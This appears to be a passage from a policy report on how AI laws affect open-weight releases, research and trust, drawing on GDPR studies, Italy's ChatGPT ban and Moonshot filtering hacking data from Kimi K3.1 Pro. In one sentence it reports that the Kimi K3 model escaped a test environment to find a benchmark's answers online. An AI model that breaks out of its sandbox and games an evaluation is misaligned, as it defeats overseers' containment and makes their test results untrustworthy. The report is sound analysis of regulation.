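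Hugging Face's records include creation dates for repositories made since March 2022, so researchers could use them to count new models month by month. They would still have to find out where each developer is based, and separate new general-purpose models from copies and minor variants. They would also need snapshots of the records from different times, because owners have had longer to delete a model from 2023 than one from 2026. A count made today would therefore exaggerate growth and might hide a slowdown.

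GovAI's release record includes regional dates from before and after August 2025, but it covers only four large companies, so it offers little evidence of whether hobbyists in the EU still publish models. Future counts will also be harder to interpret because Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, and some developers may leave the platform for that reason alone.

A cluster of models just under a legal threshold would be another useful sign of regulation's influence, because it would be hard to explain without the law. The economic model of openness definitions predicts a similar cluster of releases that only just qualify as open source.

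### What people who run open models think of regulation

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied people who use open models on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit community whose members run and adapt models on their own computers. They used software to find relevant topics in more than 52,000 posts written between March 2023 and January 2025, then selected 134 of those posts and 2,270 comments. One researcher coded these for recurring themes and discussed the results with the rest of the team.

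Members thought regulation dampened openness, and cited SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They thought its "kill switch" requirement was incompatible with open distribution, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's machine. Critics in the community suspected that large companies were using safety as a pretext to control the market. Members also predicted that if trusted sites could no longer host models, people would download them from less secure sources, such as "a random torrent".

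These views show what worried a group of enthusiasts, but they are weak evidence about the current laws. The posts end six months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, and SB 1047 never took effect. The researchers did not count how many members held each view, and they chose the posts with the most comments, which may favour controversial subjects. The passages on regulation contain opinions and forecasts, but no cases of someone deciding against publishing a model. Members also saw little danger in misuse, so they had less reason than most people to think a rule might be justified.

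The study is more useful for understanding what would be lost if model sharing slowed. One member shared a modified model called WizardVicunaLM and the method for training it, but lacked the computing power to make larger versions. Other members donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared compressed copies that ran on cheaper hardware. If a legal worry had stopped the first member from posting, the later versions would probably not have existed either, and repositories would contain no record of the loss.

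These experiments can also be very cheap. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. An hour of legal advice could cost more than an entire project on that budget. This is the best reason to expect small developers to be more sensitive to unclear rules than large companies are, even if nobody ever fines them.

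Besides regulation, members complained about expensive hardware, software that was hard to install and open models that performed worse than commercial ones. Any of these problems could cause a fall in uploads, and better tools could increase uploads enough to hide a deterrent effect from regulation.

Many members of the community cared more about what they could do with a model than about whether it met a formal definition of open source. They accepted restrictive licences whose commercial limits they would never reach. The AI Act's open-source exemption is stricter, so a developer can satisfy most of the community without qualifying for the exemption, and will feel little pressure from users to change the licence.

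### Removing abilities before release

The developer of an open-weight model cannot choose who uses it once the weights are public. The responsibility statements on Hugging Face are a weak response to this problem. Developers can also change the model before releasing it, as the Chinese developer Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

Moonshot noticed that its model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training progressed, although the company had not set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the ability to security material in the general data for an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the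 removal could not erase what K3 had already learned.

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In each task, the model received a program with a recently disclosed flaw, in both source and compiled form, and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The unfiltered version succeeded in 90.5% of tasks and the released model in 81%.

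Whether this is a large reduction depends on the comparison. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3 had scored only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new model's score was still about 48 points higher than K3's, compared with about 57 points without the removal, so it kept roughly five-sixths of the improvement.

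AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This was a more modest aim than making the model harmless. Moonshot argued that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removal also kept Kimi from beating another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

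This standard will allow more dangerous open models as closed ones improve. Thinking Machines describes a somewhat different approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It widens access in stages, and for its Inkling models it mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open models already pose. The company considers it important, but not sufficient, to find that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier. Both companies apply their standards themselves, and both standards depend on what other developers have already released.

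Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on its own services on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that they are on Hugging Face for anyone to deploy. Outsiders can now test the released model's hacking ability. They cannot repeat the comparison with the unfiltered version unless Moonshot shares that version too, and publishing it would defeat the purpose of filtering. A regulator or trusted evaluator could check the comparison privately.

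### Whether a rule asked for the removal

No rule appears to have required Moonshot to remove the data, and Moonshot attributed the removal to its own release principle. The AI Act comes closest, since it would require Moonshot to reduce serious risks if K3.1 Pro fell in the Act's systemic-risk tier and was offered in the EU, but it does not prescribe filtering training data. K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token, a model with that many would reach the tier after training on about 16 trillion tokens. That is a plausible amount for a model of this size, though Moonshot's announcement does not give the total.

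The company also had reasons to be careful that had little to do with legal duties. In July, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' testing bodies, jointly examined K3 before its weights came out (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Constantin reports that K3 drew more scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and that the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

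China proposed export controls on AI technology on 16 October, a week before the launch. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. The draft covers the same subject as the data Moonshot removed, but it seems to have come too late to prompt the removal. Moonshot had to filter the data before training on it, and a week would have been very little time to train and test a model this large. The company might have known about the government's plans earlier, though nothing published so far shows that it did.

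The draft would also leave much of open model sharing alone. According to another AsiaOne report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption clearly helps people who pass on or modify an already public model, but it may not cover the first publication of new weights, which are not public until the developer uploads them.

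If first publication needs a licence, the exemption gives Chinese developers a reason to publish before the controls become final. Some r/LocalLLaMA members had suggested that companies release weights partly to make later legislation unenforceable, and the draft would give early release a legal advantage. If Chinese developers release unusually many models in the weeks before the final list takes effect, especially models with strong security skills, that would be evidence that they had responded to the exemption.

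## Surveys of developers and natural experiments from earlier rules

Researchers can learn about models that nobody uploaded and features that companies dropped before launch by surveying developers or by comparing places and periods with and without a rule.

### What companies told interviewers about the AI Act

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) is an interview study of the AI Act commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. The researchers held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose people to cover a range of organisations, including start-ups, BMW, SAP and civil society groups. A sample like this is useful for identifying problems, but it cannot show how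 many companies have them.

Most interviewees supported the Act's aims, and SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. The companies complained mainly about duplication and uncertainty. The online bank N26 estimated that one of the Act's assessments overlapped by about 90% with a German banking rule the bank already follows. The forklift maker Jungheinrich objected to producing and updating "20 or 50 required documents". Others could not tell whether their products were "high-risk", the Act's category for sensitive uses such as recruitment. The duties for that category were then due to start in August 2026.

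Some complaints concerned general-purpose models. If a company fine-tunes another developer's model heavily enough, the law treats the company as the provider. BMW asked who must then supply the copyright policy and the cybersecurity information, which only the original developer has. A small legal technology firm had a similar problem with open models, because it could not see how their developers had trained them. Interviewees also said customers were turning to large, established suppliers, assuming these were more likely to comply.

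The interviews contain some evidence that companies changed their behaviour. Some avoided high-risk products, and others postponed compliance until an authority existed to enforce it. Tiplu, a medical software company, had seen tenders that required a product to meet all current and future legal requirements "that may apply". These buyers were already requiring suppliers to comply with the law, but in terms too vague to check.

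Companies wanted later deadlines, ready-made templates, a single point of contact and one set of documents that would satisfy several laws. Civil society groups opposed a general delay. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, said that companies had helped cause the delays they now cited as a reason for postponement. He also expected short-staffed authorities to enforce very little at first, with or without an extension. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights group, suggested exempting only small and medium-sized companies from strict enforcement for two years. The researchers recommended clearer duties for modified models and more reliance on existing rules for each sector.

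### A survey of small technology companies

The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, surveyed such companies in Europe and the United States. Jones (2025), in Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, reports that one-third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, mostly on data handling and safety checks, while 60% had not. Nearly 60% of the European companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of the American ones.

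Almost half of small American companies also blamed regulation for delays, although the United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The gap of about 16 percentage points is therefore a better guide to how Europe differs than the 60% figure, but it still reflects regulation in general, including privacy law. A removed feature is not always a loss, since the law is intended to stop companies from collecting data they have no right to collect.

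Self-selection could easily inflate the figure of one-third. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have removed a feature. If 40% of those companies answer a survey because they are annoyed, but only 20% of the other 800 answer, the survey gets 80 answers from affected companies and 160 from the rest. One-third of respondents then report removing a feature, although the true share is one-fifth.

Respondents may also want to influence policy. Jones's article appeared in October 2025 and the Bertelsmann study in November, when the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act. The App Association's president used the survey to call for a pause. Even honest answers can be biased, because a company that hopes for a later deadline will tend to remember the costs and overlook what it would have done anyway. One interviewee in the Bertelsmann study, the head of research at the recruitment technology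 company Empion, said the Act was about a thousand pages long, though it takes up 144 pages in the EU's Official Journal.

Companies speaking under their own names can have the opposite motive, since customers may be reading. The same interviewee said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" for Empion, but that compliance was "virtually impossible" for smaller companies. Both statements may be true, but they are also what a supplier would say if it wanted to reassure customers and soften the law. Surveys would be more convincing if they asked for the date and cost of each dropped feature and the legal provision behind it, because researchers could check some of those answers.

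### How difference-in-differences works

A natural experiment arises when a rule applies in one place or period but not in another, for reasons unrelated to the outcome researchers want to measure. Researchers usually analyse one using difference-in-differences. Suppose developers in a country with a new rule launched 50 AI features per month before the rule and 48 afterwards. In a similar country without the rule, the number rose from 40 to 46.

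| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the rule | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| Country without it | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Estimated effect | | | −8 |

The first country went from 50 to 48 features a month, while the second went from 40 to 46. Without the rule, the first would probably also have gained 6 and reached 56, so the estimated effect is (48 − 50) − (46 − 40) = −8 features a month. Looking only at the first country would put the loss at 2.

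Comparing a country that adopted a rule with one that did not assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can check whether the two moved together in earlier years, but that does not exclude a second event that affected only one of them. The estimate is also distorted if the rule affects developers in the comparison country.

### Venture investment after the GDPR

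The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. After the law took effect, the number of weekly deals for EU ventures fell by 17.6% relative to American ventures, and the average deal size fell by 39.6%.

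The researchers later extended the data to cover January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the publisher of the final paper, reports 26.1% fewer deals a month than if Europe had followed the American trend. The reduction was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. A general European slump would not obviously have hit data-dependent companies harder, so this pattern strengthens the case that the GDPR caused the drop.

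The timing also supports this. The published version of *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* reports much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterward. The reduction was largest in the first six months after the law took effect, and only part of it lasted through the next six. A study of the AI Act that stopped after six months could therefore overstate the law's long-term effect.

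The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because money can move between Europe and America. If ten deals moved from Europe to America, the method would report an effect of −20, because it would count both Europe's loss and America's gain. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so such shifts probably do not explain the whole gap. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also found that American investors less often led European funding rounds or invested in them alone. This matters because venture investment has averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, and European start-ups rely on American money to narrow the gap, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*.

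### The apps that disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but the number rose to 600,000 around the time the GDPR took effect. The researchers concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%.

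Unlike the investment study, this one has no real comparison group, because the GDPR covers any company that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever the company is based. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figures ranged from 37.7% to 50%. A plain difference-in-differences comparison would find little or no effect on exit. Janßen and colleagues take the similar exit rates to mean that the law affected developers worldwide, but the rates could also be similar because something other than the law removed the apps.

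Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued in a reply that Google had removed the apps. The company announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in ten years. On one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store had no comparable drop that year because Apple had always removed old apps.

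However, Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. The evidence that the GDPR discouraged new apps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it removed a third of the old ones. The number of new apps had begun to fall in both stores before the law took effect, which could mean that developers were preparing for it or that the app boom was already ending.

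The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These answers are direct evidence that the law stopped some products. They cannot confirm the loss of a third of all apps, partly because the survey did not reach developers who had left the business.

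Many of the lost apps were worth little. The apps that left around the time the GDPR took effect made up a third of the store but had an average combined market share of only 3.3%. Some were probably harmful, such as the clones the Oxford researchers describe, which copied a paid app's code and added advertising trackers, taking income from the original developer. Among apps that asked for access to sensitive information, such as location or contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. If the GDPR caused this pattern, it did roughly what a privacy law should do.

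The apps that were never released are a bigger concern. The number of new apps fell by about 47%, and the number that reached 10,000 installations within a year, previously about a fifth of new apps, fell by 44%. The law apparently kept out good apps as well as bad ones, because developers could not tell in advance which ideas were good. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. Their estimate relies on a model of demand that assumes the missing apps were a random selection, and it leaves out the value of better privacy.

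### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked Italian users, addressed the authority's concerns and restored access four weeks later. The suspension was sudden and affected only one country, so it suits difference-in-differences much better than the GDPR does.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the GitHub records of Italian programmers with those of Austrian, French and Spanish ones, covering more than 36,000 people for four working days before the suspension and four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, though Italians resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Less experienced Italians became more productive, and were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after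 the suspension. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a brief drop in software releases.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found nearly the opposite. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. While ChatGPT was suspended in Italy, Italians' output fell by 6.4% relative to the others, and their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. Access to ChatGPT raised novices' output the most, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that novices did better without it.

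The two studies may disagree partly because they differ in length. Programmers can spend a few days finishing work in progress before they miss a tool. Four weeks is also a more useful period for judging a rule. Bonabi and colleagues found that programmers shared 9.6% more knowledge, for example by reviewing each other's code, once ChatGPT returned. Their equation compares those weeks with the weeks before the suspension, when Italians also had ChatGPT, so access alone cannot explain the increase. Italians may have been catching up on postponed work, or something else may have changed in Italy that spring.

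In finance, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. The investment firm Mirova, summarising an earlier version of that work, reports that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 8.7% worse during the suspension.

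These studies all measure what users lose when a product disappears, not what a developer does when it has to write a safety framework. They probably understate the loss, because Italian programmers could still use GitHub's coding assistant, and searches for VPN services, which can disguise a user's location, jumped within days. The results are most relevant to compartmentalised releases that leave out a region. The American order of June 2026 allows no similar comparison between countries, because Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos everywhere at once.

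### Studies of AI laws themselves

No published study has used a natural experiment to measure how the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, or any American state AI law, changed what developers do. Researchers have begun to study the AI Act's announcement and adoption, using data on patents and medical devices.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, analysed 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They compared the EU with the United States and with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble the EU before each law. They found no fall in European patenting after the GDPR, the EU's climate programme or the AI Act, and the EU did better than the United States in AI. They attribute part of this to EU subsidies for chips and digital research in the same years.

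The result provides little evidence about the duties that began in August 2025. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing, and the database dates from February 2026, so it can contain very few inventions from after the duties began. Patents are also a poor measure of open experimentation, because hobbyists who share a modified model seldom patent it. Counting new companies could produce a different result.

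In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) studied AI-based medical devices over six years and found no lasting, statistically significant change in approvals or patent filings after the Act was announced. This is some evidence against the idea that companies left as soon as regulation was announced, at least in an industry long used to strict rules.

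### From privacy law to frontier developers

The GDPR applies to a student with one app as well as to Google, whereas most of the state laws' duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for companies of any size. Compliance work costing $100,000 a year would put an app that earns $50,000 out of business, but even $5 million a year would be only 1% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. A wave of closures like the one in the Play Store is therefore very unlikely among frontier developers.

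The GDPR also put advertising income at risk. In the German survey, 38% of the developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. The state AI laws, by contrast, mainly require documents and reports, and let companies keep selling the same product to the same customers. The GDPR is a closer comparison for AI developers who use personal data, because it applies to them and is the main regulatory reason for delayed models in Europe.

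The findings apply better to the EU's basic duties, which apply regardless of revenue. They also fit downstream developers in high-risk fields, who resemble the young, data-dependent ventures that lost the most investment. For these companies, the GDPR studies give good reason to expect that some products won't launch and some investors will hold back, especially in the first months. The effect could differ considerably in size, since the GDPR has no equivalent of the AI Act's partial exemption for open models.

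There are so few large developers that a law's effect on them would be hard to measure even with a perfect comparison group. The same problem already limits the European release record. The GDPR studies could average over thousands of deals or millions of apps. But if one of five equally active frontier developers halved its releases for reasons unrelated to a law, the group's total would fall by 10%, and a researcher could easily mistake that for the law's effect.

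## Research freedom and operational trust

Mandatory checks and restricted access trade research freedom for trust only if the same measure both limits what researchers can obtain, modify and publish and gives buyers, users and governments grounds for relying on a model. People who defend or attack AI rules often assume that this tradeoff is necessary. But a rule could hinder researchers without giving anyone better evidence, and some measures help both researchers and buyers.

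### The AI Act's research exemption

The AI Act has two main exclusions for research. In the text archived by ETO, a technology policy data project, the Act does not apply to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", or to research, testing or development before anyone places a model on the market or puts it into service. According to a recital in AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the law, other systems remain covered even if researchers use them, so the Act still applies to a commercial chatbot when a laboratory experiments with it.

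Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers can lose this protection by publishing. Machine-learning researchers often post their code and trained models on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a paper. Under the Act, a supplier places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. The first exclusion mentions putting a model into service but not placing it on the market, and the second ends once the model is on the market. If posting the weights counts as placing the model on the market, neither exclusion applies. They add that uploading a model may not count as research, because the investigation could be complete without it.

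Much depends on what "commercial activity" means. Under the EU's general guide to product law, this depends on how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions, and occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't count as commercial. A laboratory that posts one model with a paper looks more like a hobbyist than like a software company. Wernick and Meding prefer a broader reading, because the Act expressly covers public authorities and many of its high-risk categories concern public services. That is a good reason to include a welfare office that builds a system for screening claimants, but a weaker one to include a laboratory that posts its weights once. There is no case law on this yet.

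Wernick and Meding conclude that conferences require researchers to publish their models, but elsewhere they say, more accurately, that major conferences encourage it. A worried researcher can usually publish the paper and withhold the weights, which makes it harder for others to check the results or build on them. The legal question could also come up even if no regulator raises it, because the research ethics rules of ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, require compliance with the Act.

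### A university group posts a model

Suppose a university group downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, which is enough for the model to count as general-purpose. The group fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens of teaching material, publishes a paper and posts the new weights on Hugging Face.

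Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. In this case the threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 operations. The group used 4.8 × 10^19, one five-thousandth of that, and would have had to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed it.

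If the group could neither find out nor estimate how much computing the original model took to train, the threshold would be a third of 10^23 operations. For this model, that is about 690 billion tokens, still far more than the group used.

| What the group does | How the Act probably treats it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model in its laboratory | Research before any release | None under the AI Act |
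| Publishes the paper | The paper describes a model but does not supply one | None |
| Posts the weights | Possibly a placing on the market, but the fine-tuning is far below the threshold | None as a model provider |
| Posts weights after training on more than 5 trillion tokens | The group becomes a provider if the posting is a commercial activity | Copyright policy and training-data summary for the new data, plus documentation of the changes unless the licence qualifies as open source |
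| Adds a public demo that grades exams | The model and its interface together form an AI system, possibly a high-risk one | Possibly the high-risk duties, however little computing the group used |

Data protection law applies throughout if the teaching material contains personal data, such as students' essays. If several universities develop a model together, the Commission would usually treat the coordinator as the provider.

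A group above the threshold might license its model for "research use only" to show that it has no commercial purpose. But under the Commission's guidelines, such a licence is not open source, so the group would lose its exemption from the documentation duties. A licence that allowed commercial use would keep the exemption but make it harder to argue that the model was only for research.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they determine how the European Commission will enforce the Act. They remove most of the problem for ordinary fine-tuning, and the Commission expects that most fine-tuners will not become providers. Two kinds of researcher are still more exposed.

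Some research projects train a large model from scratch. The Commission raised its proposed computing threshold after a public consultation, partly because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research. A public project above the new threshold can still meet the documentation requirements, as the Swiss AI Initiative did when it earned top grades for its training-data summary. Other projects build a working tool for a high-risk use such as grading or recruitment, where falling below the threshold doesn't exempt them. Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers could publish only the weights, since the high-risk duties apply to systems, but the legal line between a model and a system is unclear.

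Wernick and Meding put the chance that the Act will influence research at more than 50%. They base this on the difficulties that the GDPR caused medical researchers, not on any count of models withheld. They consider universities an unlikely target for enforcement, and worry more that university lawyers will advise against publishing. Researchers could test whether fewer models are being released by comparing how often accepted conference papers by authors inside and outside the EU come with model weights, before and after August 2025. Because the papers would exist either way, this would pick up unreleased models that a search of Hugging Face would miss. A fall concentrated in European work on education or recruitment would be fairly convincing evidence that the Act was responsible.

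Wernick and Meding want the Commission to state when academic publication triggers the Act and whether a research-only label has any legal effect. They also want universities that must comply to get the same concessions as small companies. In its late 2025 proposal to simplify the Act, the Commission acknowledged the need for guidance on the exemptions, and stakeholders have asked for more detail, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU portal for digital public services. The Commission would have to word the guidance carefully, since a broad exemption for anything that accompanies a paper would let a company release a commercial model through its research department.

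### Researchers shut out of restricted models

No AI law requires trusted access programmes, but they limit researchers more directly than the AI Act does. OpenAI acknowledged in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, an early description of its programme, that its safeguards might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. Researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only scheme.

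Even small administrative rules can hold up research. Individual applicants need a physical security key, and a passkey on a phone cannot replace it. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, the account security setting that goes with the key is not available on organisation-managed accounts. A doctoral student with a university-managed account might therefore have to open a personal one or persuade the university to apply. The delay would hardly matter to a large laboratory, but it could use up much of a three-month project.

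Governments can also limit researchers' access to models. The news site Parameter reports that US officials rejected Anthropic's proposal to give 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. Officials reportedly feared that Anthropic's infrastructure could not serve more users without compromising the government's own use. If that was the main reason, the refusal protected the government's access but gave nobody else more reason to trust the model. It is unclear how many of the 70 organisations did research.

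*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes companies increasingly restricting models on security grounds. These restrictions hinder research, but nobody can measure how much they prevent while developers keep their figures on refusals and waiting times private.

Restrictions can also let a few researchers study more. METR's staff saw internal data at Anthropic that no public release would have included, but other researchers learned only what METR could publish.

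The kind of access researchers have limits what they can conclude. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which adds an interface, safety filters and other components. If a public chatbot refuses to write malware, the refusal may come from a filter that another product built on the same model lacks. A bank that puts the model behind its own interface therefore needs to know how the model behaves without the chatbot's filters, and it cannot learn this from tests of the chatbot.

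Independent testers also need protection from the companies whose products they test. Testers who try to break a model's safeguards may violate its terms of use and risk losing their accounts or being sued. A safe harbour protects people who do such research in good faith from these consequences. A statutory safe harbour would be firmer than a company's promise, which the company could withdraw after an embarrassing result. The statute could still require testers to report dangerous flaws privately first and not to access other people's data.

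### What would give people grounds to trust a model

The European Commission claims on its *AI Act* page that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". This could mean that people become more willing to use AI or that they have better reasons to use it. Researchers can ask people in a survey whether they would prefer a regulated or certified product, but the answers may not match what people later buy.

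An experiment could come closer. Researchers could show hospital purchasing managers descriptions of the same model, mention an independent audit in a random half of them, and compare how many managers in each group chose it. This would measure the effect of mentioning an audit, which might be as large for a worthless audit as for a thorough one. To learn whether the audit gave people grounds for trust, researchers would also have to vary the quality of the models. A useful audit should make managers more willing to buy good models and less willing to buy bad ones.

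Suppose that 80 of 100 models are safe enough for a hospital. A thorough audit passes 76 of the safe models and 2 of the 20 unsafe ones, so a hospital that buys a model that passed has a 97% chance of getting a safe one. A superficial audit passes 76 safe models and 19 unsafe ones, so the chance is 80%, the same as without an audit, though the hospital might feel just as reassured. Illinois's audits could have this weakness, since a company with an undemanding safety framework can pass them.

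### What companies disclose and who their customers are

Buyers need information about a model to assess it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 transparency indicators, covering the data, labour and computing used to build a flagship model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025.

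The 17-point fall in the average score exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised its indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter. It also added four companies that scored poorly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49 and the fall about 9 points. The two years would still not be directly comparable, because the 2024 average included five companies that the 2025 edition did not score.

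Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and its score on the Index fell from 60 to 31. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their practices to the Index also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

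The largest differences were between companies with different business models. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, took the top three places, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the Index's history. Only IBM described its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it and gave outside parties such as auditors access to it. On the indicators about how companies build their models, the four business-focused companies averaged about five times as many points as the other nine.

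Business customers are a plausible reason for IBM's disclosures, since a business can take a large order elsewhere if a supplier won't answer its questions, while a chatbot subscriber has much less influence. If they are the cause, an analyst should not credit the AI Act with the disclosures just because they appeared after August 2025.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Only four companies were business-focused, and one of them, Amazon, finished in the middle group, which averaged 36. All four prepared their own reports for the Index, compared with three of the other nine, and companies that prepared reports scored considerably higher. They may have done so because of their customers, but the Index cannot show that. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much each company values transparency, and do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of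 the most opaque subjects.

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored only slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. The Index came out in December 2025, before the Commission could impose fines and before California's law took effect, so the small difference is weak evidence of what enforcement might achieve. Large developers also published most of their training-data summaries after the Index. The next edition could help separate the two causes, because a law should raise disclosure on the subjects it covers even among companies that sell mostly to consumers.

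### Where freedom and trust conflict

The premises hold together for some measures but not for others.

| Measure | Effect on researchers | Grounds for trust | Tradeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting a dangerous model to vetted users | Most lose access | Less misuse, but little public evidence about the model | Yes |
| Letting a developer redact an evaluator's report | The evaluator can publish less | Findings from evidence that outsiders would not otherwise see | Yes |
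| Publishing test code and prompts | They can repeat and improve the tests | Buyers can have claims checked | No, both gain |
| A safe harbour for good-faith testing | They risk less by looking for flaws | More flaws come to light | No, both gain |
| Training-data summaries | Some paperwork for those who release large models, useful information for others | A partial record of sources | Slight |
| An unclear research exemption | Some may decide not to publish | None | No, nobody gains |

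Test disclosure, for example, serves both groups. If a model's training data included the questions in a benchmark, a high score may show only that the model memorised the answers. Researchers and companies choosing between models both need to know about such overlap to interpret the score. Wan and colleagues found that no developer disclosed it adequately. Publishing this information would require developers to give up some secrecy, but it would not restrict anyone's research.

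Those who favour restriction can argue that some research freedom can't be limited to researchers, because if a developer publishes the weights of a model that can find serious software flaws, criminals can download them too. Delaying attackers' access to the model benefits even a hospital that never uses it. Wernick and Meding, who want more freedom to publish, accept that uncontrolled access to some systems would be undesirable even for research. However, the argument depends on the restrictions working, and Parameter reports that unknown people gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

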